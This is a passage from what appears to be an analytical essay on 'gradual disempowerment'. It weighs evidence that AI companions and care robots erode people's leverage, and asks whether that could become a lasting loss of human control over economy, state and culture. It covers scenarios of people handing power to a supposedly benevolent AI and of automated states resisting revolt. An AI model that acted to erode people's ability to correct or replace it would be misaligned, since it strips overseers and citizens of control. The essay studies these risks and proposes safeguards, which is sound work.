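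In about 8 per cent of written answers, people described the substitution that premise 1 predicts. They said they had turned to friends, relatives or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, which made the people they asked a little more needed. But in 42 per cent of answers, people reported little or no change in their social lives.

This is the best evidence so far that AI replaces some contact between people, but the effect may be smaller in ordinary life. Participants knew they were giving up AI and may have made a special effort to see friends. They had also agreed to give it up for $40 a week, and the most attached users might have refused. Two weeks after the blocking ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, though nearly three in ten participants did not answer that survey.

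The evidence is weaker for people who use AI mainly as a companion. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, users who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person, and less time with people was associated with lower well-being. That survey measured all three at once, so it cannot show whether chatbots replaced time with people or users turned to them because they already spent little time with people.

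Some designs may bring people closer together. In a randomised trial of an app for students' well-being, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that users felt a stronger sense of belonging and felt closer to their university, while the comparison group hardly changed. These results concern feelings rather than time spent with other students, but they count against the idea that AI always pulls people apart. Human contact may still help more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which texting a randomly assigned person every day relieved loneliness more than texting an AI companion, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

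Older people living alone might gain the most, because someone who sees nobody all week has little contact for AI to replace. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes 291 older people living alone, among whom frequent users of an AI speaker became less lonely over two months. But they were not randomly assigned to use it often, so the speaker may not have caused the change. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials with 190 participants and found no significant effect on loneliness, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

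### Attachment to a provider

Companionship from AI can also increase a person's dependence on the provider. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered a language model's internal workings to make it act more or less eager to form a relationship. They had 2,028 British adults talk to one version or another for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

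People at first found the warmer versions more engaging, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the advantage shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Even so, they became more attached to these versions. They felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of conversation brought no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health.

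These users came to depend more on the AI, but a company running such a system would not need any one of them more. Users have some leverage as a group. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though many people had grown attached to the model. After many users complained, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, but removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

### Did robots replace staff in Japan?

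Japanese nursing homes are the best place to see whether care robots replace people, because the government has subsidised the robots since 2015. Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 homes in 2017, and 26 per cent had at least one robot. Homes that buy robots may be better run or more desperate for staff than others, so the researchers used differences in how many robots each prefecture planned to subsidise. Those plans affected whether homes bought robots but presumably had no other effect on staffing.

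They estimate that robots increased the number of care workers by 28 per cent and the number of nurses by 39 per cent. Homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff. These effects seem large for devices such as bed sensors, and in a direct comparison, staffing differed by only 3 to 8 per cent between homes with and without robots.

All of the increase came from workers on flexible contracts, who are often part-time and get fewer benefits. A home that replaced one full-time carer with two half-time ones would appear to have more staff, even though residents got no more hours of care. The survey did not record hours, so it cannot show whether residents' time with carers rose or fell. Hours matter because *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality* found fewer pressure ulcers in Japanese homes that had more full-time-equivalent staff per resident.

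Using later data from the same country, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) also found in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* that employment rose in homes that adopted robots. Care workers shifted some of their effort towards tasks that need a human touch. Residents had fewer pressure ulcers and staff restrained them less often, but there were more falls in homes that used robots to help residents move about. These are correlations, and well-managed homes may do better for other reasons.

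Robots can reduce contact even when nobody loses a job. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32 per cent of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced visits to residents' rooms. Some of those visits would only have woken a sleeping resident, but others may have been a chance to talk.

Care homes had good reason to keep all the staff they could get, since Japan expects to need about 570,000 more care workers by 2040. The government also hopes to get more from each worker. The Digital Agency's *Productivity Improvement Dashboard for Nursing Care Settings* uses the ratio of staff to residents as a measure of productivity gains. If robots could reliably wash and lift people, the shortage that now protects carers' jobs would become a reason to replace carers with robots.

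### Needed but weak

Being needed doesn't always give people leverage. Many carers are poor and exhausted, even though others depend on them. Suppose a woman looks after her father while her brother does nothing. If she stopped, her brother would have to pay £600 a week for carers, so he depends on her a great deal. But he can ignore her complaints because he knows she won't abandon their father. In Clark and colleagues' game, she is a citizen for whom leaving is worse than putting up with the loss.

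If a woman looks after her father, a machine that could do the same for £50 a week would let her leave with a clear conscience. It would also cut the most her brother would pay her to stay from £600 a week to £50, because he would no longer need her. A machine that only kept watch at night might strengthen her bargaining position. She could sleep, keep a job and insist that her brother take his turn, while the family still could not manage without her.

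The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay explained this weakness in *Love's Labor* (1999). Someone who looks after a helpless person can seldom earn a full living as well, so she depends on a husband, an employer or the state to support them both. Whoever provides that support can set the terms. She has leverage over the person she cares for, but that person usually has little to give her.

Paid carers have more freedom to leave, and many do. In 2017, the ratio of vacancies to applicants for care work in Japan was about twice the national average, yet care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, only 7 per cent more than the average minimum wage. One likely reason for the low pay is that the government fixes what homes can charge, so a home short of staff can't raise its fees to pay more. Carers may also hesitate to strike because their patients would suffer before their employers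 did.

Care workers can win when they act together. In October 2018, about 8,000 women who worked for Glasgow's city council, many of them home carers, went on strike for two days over equal pay. Refuse collectors, most of them men, would not cross the picket lines. The following year, the council agreed to pay roughly £500 million in compensation. The women had also been winning in court, which gave them leverage besides the strike.

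Robots could raise or lower paid carers' bargaining power. If lifting no longer hurts their backs, carers can stay in the job longer and gain experience that is hard to replace. But more people could then do the work, including part-timers with little training, so each carer would be easier to replace. The growth in flexible contracts in Japan is consistent with carers becoming easier to replace, though these contracts may also suit workers who want shorter hours.

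Grandparents are in a better position than most unpaid carers because they can usually refuse. A grandmother who minds a toddler three days a week lets her daughter work, which gives the daughter good reason to keep her happy. Even without AI, population change has weakened many grandparents' position. *The Human Geography of Care* (Growney, Zaloom and Carstensen, 2025) reports that only 6 per cent of American ten-year-olds had four living grandparents in 1900, compared with 40 per cent in 2000. The average 65-year-old had seven grandchildren in 1950 and has three today. Parents therefore have more grandparents to choose from, and each grandparent has fewer families that might need help.

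Dykstra and Hagestad (2016), in *How demographic patterns and social policies shape interdependence among lives*, describe public childcare as lightening the dependence between generations. An AI system that could look after a small child would lighten it further, as it did in the invented family. No machine can yet take charge of a toddler, but a ten-year-old can already ask a chatbot instead of her grandfather for help with her homework.

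### Whether caring creates obligation

In the families that pensions changed, affection often protected people who were no longer needed. But that affection may depend on giving care. Growney and colleagues quote the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who wrote that we do not so much care for children because we love them as "love them because we care for them". If she is right, a family that left all its care to machines could lose some of the affection that was supposed to protect people once they were no longer needed.

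Dykstra and Hagestad report that men who take paid parental leave are later more involved in bringing up their children, especially if they are highly educated. They are no more involved than other men in looking after their own frail parents. This fits the idea that caring for someone creates a bond with that person rather than a general habit of caring. But men who take leave may have been keener fathers to begin with.

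Several philosophers have built theories of obligation on care. Kittay argues that people can owe care to those who cannot repay it. Her model is the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. The baby will never repay the doula, but everyone was once a baby, so society as a whole owes support to those who provide care. Alasdair MacIntyre reached a similar view in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). People become able to think for themselves only because others looked after them when they could not, and most will need such help again. MacIntyre concludes that they belong to networks of giving and receiving, in which they often owe help to people who never helped them.

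The political theorist Joan Tronto was more concerned with people who avoid caring. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), she called their position "privileged irresponsibility". A man whose wife and cleaner do all the care around him doesn't have to notice how much of it there is or what they give up to do it. AI could extend this privilege to nearly everyone. This would exploit nobody unless machines turn out to have interests of their own, but people might still lose the habit of noticing what others need.

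Dependence on human care also does serious harm, which advocates of mutual dependence can overlook. Growney and colleagues report that two in five family carers in the United States experience high emotional stress and one in five high physical strain, and that this strain contributes to a higher risk of death. The people they look after often feel like a burden, and a significant minority of older people suffer physical or financial abuse from younger relatives. But in a 2014 survey, 88 per cent of carers said caring was rewarding.

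Disabled activists have objected to the idea of being cared for. Jenny Morris, a British writer and campaigner, argued in 1997 that treating disabled people as objects of care had made them seem powerless. Many activists wanted money to hire assistants who would follow their instructions, so they would not have to be grateful to relatives. A robot that helps a man feed himself serves the same aim. He may enjoy his daughter's company more when he doesn't need her to feed him.

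This reply is persuasive about help that people find humiliating or exhausting, but less so about company and advice, which people often enjoy being asked for. It also assumes that the disabled person controls the assistant. Someone who hires a human assistant can dismiss them and find another, but a robot may stop working if its maker goes bankrupt or ends the user's subscription.

### From personal ties to politics

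Ties of care can matter politically because some people cannot defend their own interests. MacIntyre argued that those who cannot reason for themselves have a political voice only if others stand in for them. Parents did this in Pennsylvania in 1971, when their association sued the state because its schools could turn away children with intellectual disabilities. The state agreed to educate them, and in 1975 Congress required every state that took federal education money to do the same for disabled children. The children had no economic leverage, but their parents had votes and lawyers, and knew from daily life that their children could learn.

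If AI looked after such people, fewer others might know them well enough to act for them. Conversely, Growney and colleagues argue that caring for neighbours makes people more active in their communities and spreads power more evenly between them, but they do not measure these effects.

Personal ties can affect whether people vote. In an experiment in Denver and Minneapolis, the political scientist David Nickerson (2008) sent canvassers to homes with two registered voters. At some homes they urged whoever answered the door to vote, and at others they talked about recycling. About 60 per cent of the effect on the person who answered passed to the other voter. Someone who lives alone and gets company from a chatbot has nobody at home who could pass that effect on to them.

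Ties also matter when political action is dangerous. In 1964, the Freedom Summer campaign recruited mostly white students to help black people register to vote in Mississippi, where opponents murdered three of the campaigners. The sociologist Doug McAdam found that accepted applicants were more likely to go if they had close friends who were also going. In Leipzig in 1989, people were also more likely to join the protests if their friends were critical of the regime.

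But these were mostly ties between people who acted together rather than ties of care. Few of the students who went to Mississippi had ever looked after the people whose rights they were defending. A friendship that began at a university or a church can have the same political effect as one that began with a favour, and AI would not necessarily prevent either kind. It could even free tired carers to go to meetings.

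AI care could plausibly weaken collective action, but this link is almost entirely unmeasured. There is good evidence that personal ties help bring people into politics, and in one randomised trial AI slightly reduced contact over two weeks. None of the trials of AI companionship reports whether people became less willing to vote, protest or speak up for one another. It is also unknown whether the small effect Zhao and colleagues found would grow over many years, or whether losing ties of care in particular would matter.

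The Nordic countries give some reason to doubt that care supplied by AI would weaken ties between people. Their public services have taken over much of the heavy care from families, and their citizens still vote, volunteer and trust one another at some of the highest rates in the world. However, those services employ many people, so care has moved from relatives to other people, who can also act on behalf of those they look after.

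Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse in a Berlin care home for the elderly, complained repeatedly that it had too few staff to look after residents properly. In 2004 she took the matter to prosecutors, and her employer later dismissed her. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that Germany had failed to protect her freedom of expression. A care home staffed mostly by machines would have fewer people to witness neglect, and whether its AI systems reported it would depend on how the operator had set them up.

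## Would lost leverage become a lasting loss of control?

Residents of a care home run by machines could still vote, own property and sue the operator. Premise 5 is that nothing like this makes up for the leverage people lose when nobody needs them. Even if the premise is true, people might lose influence for a while and then win it back, as the citizens of many dictatorships have done. Gradual disempowerment is a larger claim, because the loss has to last. Three more things would have to happen:

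1. People lose influence over the economy, the state and culture together, so they can't use one of them to correct the others.
2. Their formal powers, such as votes, property rights and access to the courts, stop working, or people give them up.
3. They cannot get their influence back.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace possible routes to catastrophe step by step and warn that evidence for one step does not support the whole route. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that people lose influence over all three systems, a 40 per cent chance that their formal powers then fail, and a 30 per cent chance that they then cannot recover. The chance of a lasting loss of control is 6 per cent. But if each loss makes the next much more likely, so that the last two figures are both 80 per cent, the chance rises to 32 per cent.

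### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the losses would reinforce one another because the economy, the state and culture are closely connected. In the past, these connections have often helped people. In Britain, for example, a change in culture changed the law, which then changed the economy. In the 1790s, hundreds of thousands of Britons gave up sugar from slave plantations, and many more later signed petitions against slavery. Together with revolts by enslaved people, this pressure helped persuade Parliament to abolish the profitable slave trade and eventually slavery itself in most of the empire.

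AI could make the same connections work against people. As AI companies earn a larger share of income, they can spend more on politics. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* describes backers linked to OpenAI and the investment firm a16z putting $100 million into American politics. It suggests that they meant to fund the opponents of politicians of any party who criticised their agenda, to scare others out of supporting regulation. With weaker regulation, AI companies could grow faster and have more to spend on politics.

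Politics might also change for people who live on state payments. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that many citizens would become "full-time activists", because persuading the government would be their only way to get richer. A government might respond well to this pressure, as American governments have to pressure from pensioners. Or it might come to see its citizens mainly as a source of demands and use AI to keep them quiet.

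The evidence is thinnest for culture. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce more of what people read and watch, which could change the ideas that spread and how people feel about relying on AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for early signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. It searched for those that might distort users' picture of reality, lead them to value judgements that were not really their own, or prompt them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried a severe risk of this kind, though the rate was much higher when people discussed their personal lives.

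Even a rate as low as one in 2,000 would mean 50,000 severe cases a day if users had 100 million daily conversations. But Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm in single conversations. A society could lose control of its culture even if every conversation were harmless, for example because people stopped writing for one another.

### Staying rich while losing influence

Many people would accept relative disempowerment, in which they live well but have little say over what happens, if they could be sure it would not become absolute disempowerment, in which they could not meet their basic needs.

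Lost leverage could become a lasting loss of control without anyone deciding to harm people. How much of a scarce resource people can buy depends on their share of all income, as well as on how much money they have. Suppose people and companies all spend the same fraction of their income on electricity. When people receive 60 per cent of all income, they get 60 per cent of the electricity. If their share of income falls to 2 per cent, so does their share of the electricity, and the supply would have to grow thirtyfold for them to use as much as before. They could cut back on other things to buy more, but they would be bidding against much richer buyers.

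A government could prevent this by reserving some electricity and land for people. That would cost little in a very rich economy, but people would still need enough influence to insist on it. Relative disempowerment is therefore dangerous even for someone who cares only about living comfortably.

### How votes, property and courts could fail

People can keep a formal power long after it has stopped giving them any influence. A bill passed by the British Parliament still needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how voters could end up in a similar position by handing one decision after another to AI because it seemed more capable or reliable. Each choice could be reasonable, yet together they could weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change the rules.

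Officials can also ignore a legal right, and a court can do little when nobody with power wants to carry out its decision. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over the Cherokee nation's land. The Cherokee also had treaties and a written constitution. But Georgia wanted the land and did not need the Cherokee, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce the ruling. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee to leave, and thousands died. Most Cherokee could not vote in American elections, so today's citizens have a protection that they lacked.

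People might also give up their powers willingly. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco's AI industry regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he did not prefer this future but could see no other once superintelligence existed. If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned with them, the essayist Scott Alexander would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's.

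Alexander's argument depends on people being able to check an AI's goodwill before they give up the power to correct it. Teslo doubts that they could, and asks how most of humanity would have consented to giving up that power. If the AI were benevolent, people might never regret the decision. But they would be relying entirely on its goodwill, with no other protection if they had misjudged it.

### Whether people could recover

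Sienicki and Sienicki separate people's current influence, *H*, from the probability that they avoid losing it permanently, *Q*. *H* runs from 0 for no influence to 1 for strong influence. Poles had a low *H* under martial law in 1981, with very little influence over their government. But the loss was not permanent, and by 1989 they had a non-communist prime minister. A country could also have a high *H* and a low *Q* if its people still made the important decisions but were losing the skills and institutions they would need to take back control later.

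For the same reason, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that dependence doesn't have to lead to disempowerment. Passengers depend completely on a pilot during a flight, but the public can still change the rules for licensing pilots. People could rely on AI for nearly everything and stay in control, as long as they could replace it or change its instructions.

But most of the evidence that people can regain lost influence comes from countries whose rulers needed their people. Strikes in 1988 helped push Poland's government into talks. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them attempts to overthrow a government or end an occupation. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Nonviolent campaigns did better largely because more people joined them,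 who could refuse to work or obey, and because soldiers and police were more likely to change sides.

A government with automated workers and weapons would be much less exposed to either threat. Chenoweth has since found that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 2010s, and suggests this was partly because organisers relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes. If so, people who can still march but have no work to withhold would find it harder to recover what they had lost.

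### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would put up with a long decline. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways the loss could reinforce itself but none in which it provokes a reaction that slows it. People in their scenario mostly stay passive, although disruptive technologies have repeatedly led people to organise and fight back.

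They might even react before the technology arrives. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect to lose control to AI might restrict it early enough to keep control. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", meaning a reaction to the expected arrival of superhuman AI that is strong enough to change how AI develops.

Countries would also react differently. The European Union has long regulated markets and protected workers, while China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that competition would push cautious countries to follow the others. Even so, a country that moved slowly would show people elsewhere a different way to live and perhaps give them a place to go.

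Jedlička's historical examples give mixed support to the idea that resistance works. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811, lost. The government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 did better. The courts hanged 19 of them and transported hundreds to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. Farmers could manage without the machines and feared arson.

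Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on AI. Studios agreed, for instance, not to force writers to use AI. The studios still needed human writers, as farmers in 1830 still needed labourers at harvest time. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers.

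Some people would side with AI companies. Jedlička expects those who depend on the companies for their jobs to defend them, and people who grow attached to AI companions may do so too. Citizens who received a dividend from the companies would have a similar reason to oppose any limit on them.

The main dispute seems to be about timing. Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution, which is more plausible for a highly automated state than for any state that exists now. If people resisted while employers and armies still needed them, they would still have leverage. Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, that a decline might continue for years before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power. Jedlička's critique makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that people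 would win.

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* reported in October 2026 that researchers worried about the problem say the time to prepare is now. One of them called it "a civilization-scale problem". Duvenaud puts the probability that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, according to a summary of the podcast interview by its host, Robert Wiblin. He thinks this could happen even if every AI system did what its operator wanted, since an obedient AI would help a company replace its staff. His estimate is a personal judgement that no existing data could confirm.

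### People who won protection without being needed

Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues compare people who have suffered absolute disempowerment to "cattle in an industrial farm". Farmers need their cattle, but the cattle fare badly because they can't withhold anything. A pet that does no work often fares well because its owner loves it. So being needed does not always protect someone, and it is possible to be safe without being needed.

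Children are the most encouraging human example. In 1900, about 18 per cent of American children aged 10 to 15 had jobs. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer described in *Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985) how American children lost nearly all their economic value to their parents between the 1870s and the 1930s, while their emotional value rose. In the same period, they gained compulsory schooling and limits on child labour. Their protection grew as their families came to need their work less, which is the opposite of what premise 2 predicts.

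But adults won these protections for them, often for reasons of their own. Men in British textile mills campaigned for a ten-hour day for women and young people, which Parliament granted in 1847. Mills could hardly run without those workers, so the men expected their own hours to fall too. Governments also benefited from healthy, educated children, who would grow up to be workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

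Disabled people have done more of their own campaigning. In April 1977, more than a hundred of them occupied a federal building in San Francisco to demand that the government enforce a law against discrimination. They stayed for almost four weeks and won, but they could not have lasted that long without help. The Black Panthers brought them hot meals, and the machinists' union helped a group of them lobby in Washington.

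Relatives helped again when Congress debated the Americans with Disabilities Act, which became law in 1990. Tom Harkin, the bill's main sponsor in the Senate, had a deaf brother and gave part of a speech in sign language. Like the parents who sued Pennsylvania over their children's schooling, Harkin had power and knew a disabled person well. Politicians also knew that they might become disabled themselves, and they would still have that reason to protect disabled people in an automated economy.

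Nazi Germany shows what can happen when a government despises people it has no use for. Its propaganda described disabled people as a useless burden. Doctors began murdering them in 1939 and had killed about 70,000 in gas chambers by August 1941. Relatives complained, and that month the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens von Galen, condemned the killings from the pulpit and warned that badly wounded soldiers could be next. Nazi leaders wanted to punish him but feared losing the support of Catholics in his region during the war. Hitler ordered a halt to the gassings, but doctors went on killing patients in secret by starvation and drugs.

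The victims had no leverage, and the little protection they got came from people the regime needed. In the democratic cases, too, most of the people who helped had votes, money or work that others wanted. If AI did nearly all the work, relatives would still love one another and voters would still have votes, but nobody could strike on another's behalf. So we can't tell from these cases whether affection and votes alone would be enough to protect people.

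Citizens of an automated democracy would have one large advantage over these groups. Children can't vote, and disabled people are a minority, so both had to persuade others to help them. People replaced by AI would be most of the electorate and could vote to protect themselves, as long as elected leaders could still get their orders carried out.

### What people could still withhold or enforce

A safeguard against disempowerment has to leave people with something they can withhold or a right they can enforce. Otherwise, it works only as long as those in charge want to keep it.

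Entrenched rights are rights that a government cannot easily repeal. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. A country could protect a basic income or a right to human judges in the same way. Anyone could then go to court to enforce it, without organising a strike or winning an election. The main weakness is that judges rely on other people to carry out their rulings. Georgia, for instance, ignored the US Supreme Court's 1832 ruling that the state's laws did not apply on Cherokee land. Entrenchment also makes mistakes hard to correct, which matters when lawmakers know so little about how AI will develop.

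Ownership stakes would let people sell their shares or vote against a company's managers. The protection these stakes offer also depends on courts, and wealth alone may not preserve power. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud notes that English kings and aristocrats once owned almost everything and still lost control of the country. But their descendants often stayed rich. The Grosvenor family has owned a large part of central London since 1677. Citizens who owned shares could likewise face relative disempowerment without absolute disempowerment, if courts continued to protect their property as reliably.

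A law could reserve certain offices for humans, so that judges, police officers and soldiers could still refuse to carry out an order. Their power would be real only if they used their own judgement. An official who has to approve 200 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. The office could then become a formality, like the monarch's assent to laws. Officials would need time to look into cases themselves, and protection from dismissal for disagreeing with the AI.

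AI systems could also act for individuals, for example by explaining a complicated law, contesting a refused payment or helping thousands of people with the same complaint find one another. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argues that a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction, would work as an extension of its user, more like prosthetic legs than like someone carrying you around. The commenter admits that corrigibility is still closer to a concept than a technical plan.

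An AI of this kind would help people use the rights and leverage they already had, but would not give them anything new to withhold. Companies and governments would have such systems too, probably better ones. People would also need to be sure that the company running the system could not turn it against them or switch it off.

Measuring human influence could help people notice that they were losing control while they still had time to act. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends tracking how many humans belong to decisive coalitions, which are groups with enough power to settle a decision. Suppose a nine-member committee decides by majority and gradually replaces its members with AI systems. With three AI members, five of the six humans can still carry any vote. With four, the humans have to be unanimous. The fifth replacement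 looks as small as the earlier ones, but it ends human control because the four remaining humans can't decide anything on their own.

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations check whether they could return to human decision-making, which would require keeping people who know how to do the work. In 2015, the US Naval Academy similarly went back to teaching officers to navigate by the stars in case an enemy disabled their satellite navigation. An agency could test itself by running for a week without AI. But if a government found that it could no longer manage without AI, citizens would still need some way to make it change course.

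Limiting how far AI can replace people is the most direct safeguard, because it keeps people needed. David Krueger, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, wants "enforceable, international limits on AI capabilities", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. He suggests that the most robust way to stop the race toward superintelligence would be to stop making advanced AI chips. Under such limits, workers would keep their power to strike, and governments would still need their taxes. Such limits would be hard to achieve because the United States and China would both have to agree to them and enforce them, even though each would gain an advantage by cheating.

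Such limits would also deny people help they badly want. A ban on care robots would keep a daughter needed by forcing her to go on lifting her father, who might prefer a machine. A ban on AI doctors would protect doctors' leverage but harm patients who can't get an appointment. Much of the harm would fall on sick, disabled and poor people, many of whom have little leverage to preserve.

A government could keep more of AI's benefits by reserving for humans only the jobs in which refusing an order protects other people. It might keep soldiers, police officers and judges human but let machines lift patients and read scans. Most people would then lose the leverage their own work gives them, and would depend on a small number of officials to refuse unjust orders. Those officials would be more likely to refuse if they came from all parts of society and returned to ordinary life after a few years,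 because they would then have to live under the government they had helped keep in power.
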